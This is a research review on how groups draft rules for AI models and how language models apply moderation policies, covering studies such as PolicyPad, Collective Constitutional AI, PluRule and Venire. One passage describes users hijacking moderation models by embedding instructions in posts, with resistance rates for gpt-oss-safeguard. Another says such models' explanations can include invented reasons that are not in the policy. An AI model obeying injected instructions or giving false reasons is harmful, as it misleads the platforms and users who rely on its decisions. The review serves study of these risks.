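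Students from outside the courses also rated the winning rules, and their scores for the two systems did not differ significantly. Some preferred the PolicyCraft rules because they were clearer about which uses of AI were acceptable, but one worried that students and instructors would struggle to keep track of them. Kuo and colleagues therefore claim only that the PolicyCraft rules had more support among the people who have to follow them, not that they were better in general.

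### Testing a rule while writing it

People who write rules for a language model can give it a draft and see how it responds. *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared editor for doing this. The idea came from 19 workshops with OpenAI, in which nine mental health experts drafted rules for chatbots over 15 weeks. The experts had no model that followed their draft, so they couldn't check whether a sensible-looking rule had side effects.

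In PolicyPad, a group writes in one document while each member privately tests the draft on sample conversations. The software gives the draft to a model as instructions, and the model writes a new reply. Members can also rewrite a poor reply together, and a second model then suggests a rule that would have produced a reply closer to theirs.

Feng and colleagues recruited 22 experts, 10 in mental health and 12 in law, and put them in eight groups of two to four. Each group wrote for 25 minutes with PolicyPad and 25 minutes with a simpler editor, which had the same test model but no built-in sample conversations or suggested rules. Groups worked on the chatbot's tone in one session and on its safety limits in the other, and the researchers varied the order.

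The groups wrote 40 novel rules with PolicyPad, or 51.9% of all the rules they wrote with it, compared with ten (18.2%) in the simpler editor. A rule counted as novel if it added something to the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic had published for their models, or to principles from an earlier study with legal experts. One group of lawyers wrote that a chatbot should answer "what can I do" questions but refer "what should I do" questions to a lawyer.

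A novel rule isn't necessarily a good one, and experts who rated another group's work agreed about equally with the rules from both editors. Judging novelty was also fairly subjective. GPT-4.1 did the first screening, and the two researchers who made the final decisions initially agreed with a kappa of only 0.41. The experts accepted every rule the software suggested, so some of the extra novelty may have come from the model, although it based its suggestions on their edits.

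PolicyPad was less successful at bringing out disagreement. Group members rarely challenged one another, possibly out of politeness towards new colleagues. They did differ on some questions, such as whether a chatbot should act like a therapist or suggest next steps to someone with a legal problem. A group that avoids such questions can write a policy quickly, but the disagreement may return when someone has to apply it.

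### What companies did with public input

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, used public input to train a model. They used Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 US adults helped to write the constitution on Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

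The researchers removed statements that were duplicates, unintelligible, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275. They also rejected proposals that this kind of training couldn't carry out, such as having the AI report illegal activity. They then sorted participants into two opinion groups by their votes and multiplied each statement's approval rates in the two groups. A statement needed a score of about 0.72, equivalent to roughly 85% approval in each group. They set this cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

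*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. The scoring method partly answers the objection. If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one approved of a statement, it would score 0.475 and fail, even though about 79% of all participants approved. But the method protects only the two groups that the software found. As with bridging on Community Notes, a small minority spread across both sides could not block a statement.

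Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on the constitution Anthropic used for its chatbot, Claude. The public model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on language, maths, and tests of helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing to answer.

Public input therefore changed a model, but the researchers had trained that model for an experiment. They had no direct measure of how well it followed the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle.

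For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI sought public input on the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts, ranking four possible replies to each and explaining their choices. They worked alone and were not asked to read the Spec. OpenAI then had a model rank the same replies according to the Spec.

People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. That may overstate their agreement with the Spec, because OpenAI had trained the ranking model on human preference data. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

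OpenAI's researchers turned these gaps into proposed changes, partly with the help of a model, and an internal review decided which to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary, gives the details. One adopted change clarified that the model may write political content about any politician or campaign for a broad audience, as long as it doesn't exploit people's individual or demographic characteristics to manipulate them. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. It postponed a proposal to allow erotica for consenting adults, which also had considerable support, until it had done more work on safeguards.

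OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final changes matched what they had meant. It said that proposals about higher-ranking rules in the Spec were less likely to succeed, so the public had the least influence over the company's firmest rules.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes much the same arrangement. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI says public feedback has led to many changes, but it does not describe a public vote.

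*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a more recent project, used the same participants to record the reasons behind their preferences. It published about 15,000 criteria for good replies to 986 prompts. In one prompt, a manager who considers women too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. On average, participants wanted the reply to state a clear moral objection, but also to keep a neutral, non-judgmental tone. The full dataset includes both criteria, but a shorter version, which keeps at most four popular and compatible criteria per prompt, includes neither.

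To test the criteria, the researchers had 982 people rank new replies, including 297 who had not taken part before. Both versions of the dataset correctly predicted which of two replies a person would prefer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The shorter version therefore loses little accuracy, but Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. They offer the data for studying and debating how models behave, and say the criteria do not represent OpenAI's position.

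### Agreeing on the words but not the cases

People may support the same clause because they read it differently. One clause in Konya's policy on wars forbids content that mimics credible news or statements by world leaders. This clause is easy to support, but it doesn't clearly settle whether an assistant may write a satirical speech for a president.

Participants can also agree with conflicting answers. In one dialogue about vaccines with 273 people, an estimated 55% agreed that the assistant should give all available information and refer people to the CDC, the US public health agency. The same share agreed that it should avoid the subject and leave it to professionals. If the estimates are right, at least a tenth of participants must have agreed with both. An organiser who saw only one figure could mistake it for a settled preference.

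Konya and colleagues accept that their clauses need clearer definitions and more careful handling of edge cases before anyone can apply them directly. They propose further dialogues on those points, and suggest measuring ambiguity by comparing how raters interpret the policy across cases. This test could be useful because a policy with 80% support could still leave raters as divided as they would be without it. Röttger's raters agreed no better with a one-sentence definition of hate speech than with none.

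PolicyCraft makes people confront cases while they are drafting, but the rules they write can be long and repetitive. One instructor found that several of the students' rules overlapped heavily and needed combining. OpenAI reports that its staff can often reach consensus once they have written down the trade-offs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. This is encouraging, but colleagues at one company probably have more in common than the users of a global platform.

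Precise wording won't remove every conflict. Konya's method is designed to find consensus and has no direct way to settle questions on which people still disagree. Konya and colleagues suggest a simple approval vote in such cases, but this would again let a majority outvote the people a rule affects most. Shen and colleagues argue that discussion need not aim for consensus, because it can also be valuable for exposing competing interests. After such a discussion, a platform would still have to choose a rule, but it would know whose interests the rule overrides.

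### Who takes part

A random sample of 1,000 people can estimate support across a whole country to within about 3 percentage points, but its estimates for small groups are much less precise. A group that makes up 2% of the population would have about 20 members in the sample, and the margin of error for their support would be about 22 points. Konya's breakdown by race and religion is useful, but a slur may target a group too small to appear in it.

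Recruitment also leaves people out. Konya's process works only for people who are online and comfortable with technology. Huang and colleagues excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, and couldn't balance their sample by race because their survey company didn't track it. OpenAI required participants to read English. A global platform would have trouble defending that restriction, since Meta's employees say the company's AI moderation is especially prone to missing nuance in languages other than English.

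The organisers have suggested some remedies. Konya and colleagues propose local support for people with less access to technology, and dialogues by voice call or ordinary messaging app. Feng and colleagues suggest that groups affected in different ways could meet separately and send their conclusions to a larger regional or national assembly.

Huang and colleagues also argue that people may accept rules they disagree with if the procedure was fair, and that their procedure gave everyone an equal chance to contribute and vote. But an equal vote gives a small group little power over a rule about abuse directed at its own members. Chen and Lee found the same problem in simulated moderation teams that matched the US population. Konya's method already measures support in the least supportive group, so it could be adapted to address this problem. The organisers could recruit enough people from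 the targeted group to measure its support reliably, and adopt the rule only if most of them approve.

### Who has the final say

Participants could not overrule the organisers in any of these projects. Even in the PolicyCraft study, the instructors, who also co-wrote the paper, combined the students' rules into the official course policies and then asked for feedback.

Organisers also influence the outcome before anyone votes. In Konya's process, the organisers chose the background material, the questions, the experts and the clauses for the first draft, and they found the experts through their own contacts. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that biased or ignorant organisers could damage the result. They recommend standard procedures, independent checks on the organisers, openness about each decision and careful automation.

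OpenAI warns that a process with many automated steps may seem less legitimate because people find it harder to understand. In OpenAI's tests, the automated method also missed that participants would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. A researcher recognised this by reading the responses.

OpenAI's main reason for keeping the final decision is that its participants judged individual replies without considering wider effects. Someone might approve of a persuasive political message without considering what would happen if a campaign sent millions of them, or approve of erotica without considering children's safety. This is a good reason not to turn survey results directly into policy, but it doesn't explain why only the company's staff should weigh those effects. OpenAI could have told participants about the effects, let them discuss the replies and asked them again.

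## When a language model applies the rules, which contested cases should still go to people?

In policy-as-prompt moderation, a language model applies the platform's written policy to each post, whether company staff or a group of users drafted that policy. The platform gives the model the policy and the post, and the model outputs whether the post breaks a rule.

A classifier trained on raters' labels isn't given the text of the policy, so if the platform decides to allow reclaimed slurs, raters have to label new examples and engineers have to retrain the model. With policy-as-prompt, where the policy is part of the language model's prompt, someone adds a sentence to the policy and the change applies to the next post.

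The drawback is that the model's reading of vague terms replaces the raters'. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating forum, the rule against rudeness covers "excessive passive-aggression". Twenty raters would disagree about which comments break that rule, and their labels would show it. A single model will usually apply much the same standard each time, so the platform sees consistent decisions and no sign that people would have disagreed. If a model applied the one-sentence definition of hate speech that left Röttger's raters so divided, the definition could look clear to the platform.

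Reddit is giving its volunteer moderators a tool called Rules Hub, which uses AI to judge whether a post violates the "intent" of a community's rules, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026). Moderators choose whether the tool flags suspected violations for review or removes them automatically. Over 700 communities had tested it by August 2026.

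### A model built to read policies

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of language models that anyone can download. A developer supplies a policy and a text, and the model writes out its reasoning and labels the text. The models are based on an internal OpenAI tool called Safety Reasoner. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, OpenAI trained this tool on policy-labelling tasks and rewarded consistent judgements.

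OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the models received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference labels under all of them. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%. GPT-5 Thinking, a much bigger general model, scored 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%.

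These scores make the models look less accurate than they are. If there were ten policies and mistakes were independent, a model that judged each policy correctly 92.6% of the time would score 46.3%. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used or how often the people who set the reference labels disagreed, so readers can't tell plain mistakes from contested readings. On two simpler public tests, the models had F1 scores of about 83% and 79–80%, close to those of GPT-5 Thinking.

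OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform a model that reasons through a policy. Such reasoning is slow and takes a lot of computing power, so the company uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner assesses. Even so, Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power in some launches. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the gpt-oss-safeguard models for nuanced subjects, for risks with too few examples to train a classifier, and for cases where a good explanation matters more than speed.

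The model's written explanations can also include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy it received, so someone whose post is removed could get a reason that isn't in the rules.

### Thousands of local rules

Reddit is a hard test for policy-as-prompt because each community writes its own rules. On r/RoastMe, users are supposed to insult one another's appearance, which most other communities forbid. In *PluRule*, Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026) built a test from 13,371 violations in 1,989 communities, covering 2,885 rules and nine languages.

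The researchers started from public comments in which moderators told users that they had broken a rule. Software matched each of these comments to a rule in that community, and a language model discarded matches where the moderator was only discussing the rule. Three researchers checked 100 of the labels by hand and found that 96 were right. Each violation was paired with a comment from the same discussion that no moderator had replied to. The model being tested judges each comment separately, choosing from the community's rules or "No rules broken". Because violations make up half of the comments, always choosing "No rules broken" scores 50%.

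GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, scored 55.0% when given only the comment and the rules. Adding the discussion, the original post and information about which user had written what raised this to 57.7%, its best score. The best open model reached 52.4%. GPT-5.2 scored 69% on civility rules and 63% on self-promotion, but only 47% on rules requiring evidence and 43% on rules against low-effort comments.

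Kachwala and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 barely beats the baseline, which is true of its accuracy, but the two make very different mistakes. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when it saw only the comment, named the right rule for 41% of violations, while the baseline catches none. But GPT-5.2 also wrongly flagged 31% of acceptable comments. At those rates, in a feed of 1,000 comments with 50 violations, it would correctly identify about 20 violations and raise over 290 false alarms. The false alarm rate would probably be lower in practice, because PluRule's acceptable comments come from discussions that had already gone wrong.

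Some of the "mistakes" are also debatable. In a forum about Santa Monica, one user accused another of working for a local hotel's owner and insulted the owner. The answer counted as correct was the rule against calling people paid shills. GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respecting other users, which seems to fit as well. A comment also counted as "acceptable" if no moderator replied to it, even though moderators may not have seen it.

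### Showing the model past decisions

In October 2026, Mazzoni and Failla published newer PluRule results that suggest a rule's wording leaves out a lot of what moderators know. They tested two models that return a choice and a confidence score instead of written text. The better one, Jev, scored 48.4% with the rules alone and 53.6% when it also saw five similar past decisions from the same community.

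The gain was larger in the six biggest communities, which had far more past decisions to draw on. Jev's score there rose from 52.7% to 65.1%, and it named the right rule for 62% of violations, up from 37%. On a test of Facebook's hate speech policy, Jev's score rose from 29.4% to 51.6%.

One version of Jev, given past decisions but not the written rules, scored 58.9% on the full PluRule test, slightly above GPT-5.2. It could choose only a rule from those decisions or "No rules broken". But it named the right rule for just 26% of violations, and scored higher because it cleared more of the acceptable comments. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor way to choose a model for this task. Stronger general models have also come out since GPT-5.2, so neither score shows the best that current AI can do.

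Including past decisions in the prompt gives the model the moderators' reading of vague terms, but it also brings in any bias or inconsistency in those decisions, as Mazzoni and Failla warn. *Asking for It* (Samory and Pamfile, 2026) combines written rules and past decisions differently, by training small models on moderation data to pick which of a community's rules applies to a comment. These models also work for communities and rules that were not in the training data.

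### What a community could lose

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) object to policy-as-prompt in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, and their objections would hold even if models were more accurate. They argue that moderation is a way for a community to govern itself, in which moderators discuss hard cases, hear appeals and revise rules as the community changes. Moderators learn what members will tolerate by applying the rules themselves. If a model does that work, moderators lose the expertise they need to notice when a rule no longer fits.

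Moderators might also reword rules so that the model stops misapplying them, and the community's norms would then partly depend on which rules the model can apply correctly. Some moderators may keep the prompt secret to make evasion harder, but members would then be unable to see the instructions used to moderate their posts.

Communities also have limited control over the model. The developer's instructions take priority over the platform's, and both may take priority over a community's. If a forum allows a reclaimed slur but the developer has instructed the model to treat the word as hateful, the forum's rule may have no effect. Users can also try to manipulate the model by putting instructions in their posts. In OpenAI's tests, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 73% of attempts to hijack it through a user's message, and the smaller one 51%. Those tests used chat conversations,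 so the rates may differ in moderation.

Neumann and colleagues conclude that language models should only assist human decisions or supplement human discussion, partly because a model can't take responsibility for a removal. Their paper is an argument without experiments, so nobody knows how large the losses they describe would be. Some of these losses depend on how a community uses the tool. For example, Reddit moderators keep much of their influence if they review every flag, but give up most of it if they choose automatic removal. Volunteers also have little time, so the realistic alternative to a model is often a word filter rather than a careful discussion.

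The loss of expertise is harder to avoid, since it would occur even if the model made no mistakes. That is a good reason to keep giving people some of the cases, but it doesn't show that they must decide them all. Meta and other companies that are moving review from people to AI have to choose which cases people should still decide.

### How often moderators overrule each other

*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied contested cases in the moderation logs of 24 Reddit communities that had chosen to publish their logs. Most of these communities were political or controversial. The logs record 4.3 million approvals and removals over the five years ending in November 2022. The study counted a case as contested if at least two moderators, human or bot, took opposite actions on the same item, and 13.5% of cases met this definition.

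Most of these disputes began with crude software. In 87% of them, a bot acted first and a person acted last. When a bot acted first, it removed the content 95% of the time. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because the letters "tren" matched its filter for transgender topics. A person who restores such a comment is correcting an obvious error, which a language model should rarely make because it can read the whole sentence.

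The paper also reports that 46% of disputed cases involved a bot, which doesn't fit with bots having started at least 87% of them. The 46% may be the share of individual actions that bots took, since a bot's removal and a person's approval count as one action each. Only about 8% of disputes, or roughly 1% of the log, both began and ended with a human decision.

The 1% greatly understates how often moderators would disagree, because a second moderator rarely reviews a case. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies in which pairs of moderators reviewed the same Reddit comments and disagreed on 13% of them in one study and 23% in the other.

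Where moderators or bots gave a reason, trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases, compared with 5% of undisputed ones. Harassment, hate speech and brigading (when users of one community descend on another) were also more common in disputes. Moderators rarely disagreed about formatting rules. Moderators who reversed someone else's decision had served 51 days longer, on average, than the person they overruled. That is a small difference between people who may serve for years, though Alipour and colleagues describe it as experts correcting less experienced colleagues.

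### Are disputed cases inherently harder?

To measure difficulty, Alipour and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to predict the final decision from a comment's text. They then calculated how much the text helped:

score = log₂(probability of the actual decision, given the text) − log₂(probability without the text)

Suppose half of all decisions are removals, and moderators removed a particular comment. If the model had given removal an 80% chance, the score is log₂ 0.8 − log₂ 0.5, or about 0.68. If the model had given removal a 20% chance, the score is about −1.32, and the lower score means a harder case.

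Disputes between people were harder to predict than undisputed human decisions. But cases in which people had overruled bots were easier, so the finding doesn't apply to disputed cases in general. Undisputed decisions involving bots were also hard to predict. A low score is therefore not a reliable sign that a case divides people.

The researchers also gave six language models each community's description and rules, and asked whether to approve or remove a comment. The table shows macro F1, for which random guessing would score about 0.5:

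| Model | Undisputed, people only | Undisputed, bot involved | Disputed, people only | Disputed, bot involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

Alipour and colleagues' tests don't establish their conclusion that contested cases are intrinsically difficult and that better models may not be enough to resolve them. The difficulty score measures what RoBERTa could learn from the comment alone. Moderators removed one comment saying that "after the smoke cleared, it was a good experiment", and a reader can't tell why from those words. Almost 40% of the comments were in the log only because moderators had put a whole conversation under review, which the text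 of a single comment would rarely reveal.

The language models didn't see the conversation either, and all six were small or budget models. They scored only about 0.6 even on decisions that nobody had disputed, which suggests that the test left out information moderators had used. Larger models also did better on disputes between people, but only reached about the level of guessing: Llama rose from 0.39 to 0.51 and Qwen from 0.46 to 0.52. A fairer test would give a current model the conversation and the community's past decisions. The PluRule results suggest that the past decisions would help more, since the conversation and other context raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by less than 3 points.

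Stronger models may not settle these cases. The study treats the last moderator's action as the right answer, but when a team is evenly split, that answer depends on who happened to act last, and no model could predict it from the comment. A strong model might still predict that the team would split, which would help in deciding who should see the case.

### Calling a panel when moderators would disagree

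Koshy and colleagues designed Venire, an addition to Reddit's moderation queue, to do this:

- For each new comment, a rater-level model trained on past decisions predicts what every moderator on the team would decide.
- A moderator reads the comment and makes a decision. Venire recommends a panel if it expects no option to win 70% of the team, or if it expects at least 80% to disagree with that moderator.
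- If the moderator accepts, the comment stays in the queue until a set number of people have voted. They can't see earlier votes before casting their own, and the majority decides.

The researchers first simulated this with the 2021 toxicity survey. For each comment, one randomly chosen rater made the first judgement. If the comment went to a panel, a second rater voted, and a third broke any tie. A decision counted as consistent if it matched the majority of the comment's five raters. Sending just over 30% of comments to a panel produced nearly the same consistency as sending them all.

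In a more realistic test, crowd workers applied r/ChangeMyView's rule on rudeness to real comments from the forum. This time about 60% of comments had to go to a panel. The model was 62% accurate at predicting whether raters would be divided, about the same as a human rater. But its precision and recall imply that always predicting agreement would have been right about 61% of the time.

Calling a panel when the first rater's decision differed from the predicted majority improved consistency more than seeking out the most divided comments. If 80% of a team would remove a comment, one moderator will match the majority 80% of the time, and a panel of three about 90% of the time. If only 60% would remove it, the panel raises the figure to just 65%.

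Venire will also tend to call a panel when the only moderator from a targeted group disagrees with the rest, and the others on the panel can then outvote that moderator. A panel on a divided case can still be useful because it shows the team that they disagree. Three of the eight moderators interviewed at the start of the project said that discovering such disagreements could lead them to update their policies.

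Six moderators later tried Venire on real comments in a test queue. All six called panels when they were unsure, and five considered calling one when the model disagreed with them. Moderators in the earlier interviews had worried about extra work and delays, and one said that a decision after three days would come too late to matter. The researchers did not deploy Venire in a live community, so its effect on a working team is unknown.

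Venire increases the total amount of human work because a moderator still reads every comment. Suppose a team has 1,000 comments, each vote takes one minute, and two moderators would disagree on 200 of the comments. Suppose also that the 300 comments Venire ranks highest include 150 of those disagreements, and the top 600 include 180:

| Comments sent to a panel | Second votes | Tie-breaking votes | Total time |
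|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 hours |
| 300 | 300 | 150 | 24.2 hours |
| 600 | 600 | 180 | 29.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 36.7 hours |

If 300 panels are enough, as in the first simulation, the team saves 12.5 hours compared with using a panel for every case. If the team needs 600, it saves 7 hours. Either way, it spends much more time than if one person decided each case.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

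To reduce human work, a platform could let a model decide the cases it is confident about and send people the rest. Mazzoni and Failla report what happened when Jev decided only cases where its confidence was at least 0.8. In each test, Jev saw past decisions as well as the content. Per 1,000 items, their figures work out as follows:

| Test | Errors if Jev decides everything | Items Jev decides at 0.8 | Errors among those | Items sent to people |
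|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky posts, safe or unsafe | 133 | 719 | 41 | 281 |
| PluRule, six largest communities | 349 | 450 | 92 | 550 |
| PluRule, full test | 464 | 410 | 133 | 590 |
| Facebook's hate speech policy | 490 | 355 | 86 | 645 |

At one minute per item, reviewing the uncertain Bluesky posts would take people 4.7 hours and prevent up to 92 errors. On the full PluRule test, review would take 9.8 hours, and about a third of the decisions left to Jev would still be wrong. A confidence of 0.8 therefore doesn't guarantee that a decision has an 80% chance of being right.

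Conformal prediction is a way to set the threshold using labelled examples instead of trusting the model's confidence. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, applied it to comments labelled toxic or not toxic. In its simplest form, it works like this:

- Set aside some labelled comments that the model did not train on. For each one, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high score means that the model did badly.
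- Choose an acceptable error rate, such as 10%. With 99 comments, sort the scores from lowest to highest and take number (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose that score is 0.7.
- For a new comment, keep every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.
- If only one label remains, the software applies it. If both remain, a person decides.

A comment with an 80% probability of being toxic keeps only the label "toxic", because the other label has a probability of 20%. A comment at 60% keeps both labels and goes to a person. If the platform wants an error rate of 5%, it uses score number 95 instead. If that score is 0.85, a label needs a probability of only 15% to remain. The comment at 80% then keeps both labels and also goes to a person, so a lower error rate requires more human time.

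If new comments resemble the labelled ones, the remaining labels will include the correct one at least 90% of the time on average. The software's own decisions can be less accurate than that. Suppose 300 of 1,000 comments keep both labels and go to people. Those 300 can't count as errors, so all 100 permitted errors can fall among the 700 comments that the software decides, giving an error rate of about 14%.

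Villate-Castillo and colleagues tested the method with a small language model on comments that at least ten people had rated. The remaining labels included the correct one about 90% of the time, as intended. The model was wrong about roughly 41% of the comments the method would send to people, so reviewers would read about 2.4 comments for each mistake they corrected.

A 90% average can also hide a much higher error rate for toxic comments than for harmless ones. Setting a separate threshold for each label addresses this, but the model had misclassified only 35–37% of the comments this method sent to people.

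### Uncertain models and divided people

That study treated the majority vote as the "correct" label, so nobody would review a comment that split raters six to four if the model confidently predicted the majority's answer. The model's uncertainty correlated only weakly (about 0.28) with how much raters had disagreed. Conformal prediction therefore finds cases that are hard for the model, many of which may be easy for people.

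To find the others, Villate-Castillo and colleagues trained the model to predict disagreement as well:

disagreement = 1 − 2 × |share of raters who said "toxic" − 0.5|

The disagreement score is 1 when raters split evenly, 0.8 when they split six to four and 0.2 when they split nine to one. The model predicts a range for this score, and the comment goes to a person if the top of the range is above a limit that moderators choose. But one reviewer can't resolve a six-to-four split any better than one rater could. One person is enough when the model is unsure but moderators would probably agree, while a case that would probably split them needs a panel or a clearer rule. No study has yet tested this combination with a language model applying a written policy.

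It would also weaken the main advantage of policy-as-prompt, which is that a platform can change a rule in minutes. The labelled comments that set the conformal threshold reflect the old rule, so after a change the error rate is no longer guaranteed until people label new examples. With about 100 new examples, the share of comments that keep the correct label would typically be within 3 percentage points of the 90% target, and with 1,000, within 1 point. Labelling 1,000 comments at one minute each takes almost 17 hours, or 50 if three people label each one. Until the new labels are ready, a cautious platform would send people most of the cases that the change affects.

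Neither method catches a mistake when the model is confident and wrongly predicts that people will agree. To find these mistakes, a platform can have people check a random sample of its automated decisions. If 5% are wrong, a sample of 300 would contain about 15 mistakes and take five hours to review. Regular samples would also give moderators ordinary cases to judge, which could preserve some of the expertise that Neumann and colleagues expect them to lose.

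## How can outsiders check how a disagreement was settled?

A platform can check a random sample of its own decisions, but people outside the company rarely see more than the result and the name of a rule. To reconstruct how the platform settled a disagreement, they would need seven kinds of record. If the process was poor, each could reveal a different fault:

| Record | A fault it could reveal |
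|---|---|
| Who the raters were | None of them belonged to the group that a slur targets |
| The question and instructions | Raters gave personal opinions, which the company presented as applications of its policy |
| Each rater's labels | The same two people lost every vote, or one careless rater cast most of the dissenting votes |
| The rule for combining labels | The company counted ties as violations |
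| The version of the policy | The model learned from labels that raters had made under an older rule |
| The model's results by group | Good average accuracy hides frequent mistakes in one dialect |
| What appeals changed | The company restored single posts but left the model and the rule as they were |

These records are most useful together. Labels are hard to interpret without the question raters were asked, because a rater can dislike a post that breaks no rule. Even a fairly complete file can have gaps. In the Instagram case about reclaimed Arabic slurs, the Oversight Board knew how all five reviewers had decided and which policy they were applying, but it couldn't find out why three of them were wrong because nobody had recorded their reasons.

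### Recording who the raters were

In 2018 Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, which are written descriptions of language datasets, including who produced the text and who labelled it. Other researchers proposed datasheets, which also explain why a team built a dataset and how they will maintain it. Both are ordinary prose, so software can't easily read or compare them. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with Croissant-RAI, a set of 20 standard fields that a developer can attach to a dataset.

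The fields include the raters' instructions, the labelling platform, the number of labels per item and the raters' demographics. Another field covers how individual answers became the final labels and whether demographic groups disagreed systematically. The entry for DICES, the dataset of chatbot conversations, lists its raters by gender, age group and race, and records that the team removed some other raters for poor work.

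Standard fields don't guarantee useful answers. All but one of the 20 accept free text, even the one for the number of labels per item, so a company could fill them with vague phrases. Entries can also be wrong. The paper's sample entry for a large collection of web text describes the collection's biases in terms of safety ratings for conversations, which seems to be a description of DICES. Croissant-RAI also has no fields for the policy version or the results of appeals, so a platform would have to add its own.

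Publishing individual labels lets outsiders test a dataset instead of relying on its description. Other researchers have used the individual ratings from the 2021 toxicity survey to simulate juries, to test whether demographics improve predictions and to measure how much explicit hate a personalised filter would let through. They could not have done any of this with majority labels alone. Scores that correct for raters' accidental errors also require individual labels.

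### How many raters is a classifier worth?

Platforms usually describe a classifier by its accuracy, which is hard to interpret when people disagree about the right answers. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) proposes a measure called rater equivalence. It is the smallest number of human raters whose combined judgement matches other people's labels as well as the classifier does.

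Like the scores that correct for slips, this measure compares the classifier with individual raters and not with their majority vote.

Suppose 80% of raters would choose one label for each comment in a test and 20% would choose the other. Two random raters agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A panel of two that breaks ties by coin toss does no better than one person. A majority vote of three raters picks the more common label 89.6% of the time, so it matches another rater with probability 0.896 × 0.8 + 0.104 × 0.2 = 0.738.

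A classifier that picks the more common label on 85% of comments scores 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.71, which is between the scores for panels of two and three:

rater equivalence = 2 + (0.71 − 0.68) / (0.738 − 0.68) ≈ 2.5

The classifier is therefore about as good as having three people judge half of the comments and two people judge the rest.

Resnick and colleagues applied the method to an early classifier for personal attacks on Wikipedia. The classifier scored as well as a panel of 4.24 raters at first, and as well as 7.63 raters after they adjusted its probabilities to match how often people saw an attack. The 7.63 figure is quite uncertain because adding a rater to a panel of that size hardly improves its score. A classifier for the credibility of news events was equivalent to only 0.48 raters, which is less than asking one person about half of the events.

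The result depends on how the human panel's votes are combined. Reddit's vote totals predicted which of two images people would prefer as well as a panel of 2.39 raters, although most of the images had hundreds or thousands of votes. That figure combines the panel's votes using a method that learns from other items how far to trust a few votes. When the researchers instead treated the panel's raw vote shares as probabilities, so that a single vote counted as near certainty, the same totals matched a panel of 11.41 raters. A company could therefore make its classifier look better by comparing it with a panel whose votes are combined badly.

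Inconsistent raters can have a similar effect. If raters in the worked example split 60/40 instead of 80/20, and the classifier still picked the more common label 85% of the time, it would be worth about 26 raters, even though it would agree with a random person only 57% of the time. Outsiders therefore need to know how often the raters agreed. They also need separate figures for different groups, as Resnick and colleagues recommend, because a classifier could be worth five raters to the general pool and less than one to the people a slur targets.

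The method suits questions on which people can legitimately disagree, or rules where mistakes on obvious cases do more harm than mistakes on borderline ones. Resnick and colleagues prove that if every post has a right answer and all mistakes are equally serious, no fixed panel size will always give a classifier the same score as the right answers would. They think these two conditions rarely occur together when the right answers are unavailable.

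### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders some of these records. The final text, which the Council of the EU (2022) published, sets out four relevant duties:

- **Reasons:** A platform that removes or demotes a post must, in most cases, tell its author which rule it applied, why the post broke that rule and whether automation played a part. It must also send the statement, without personal data, to a public database.
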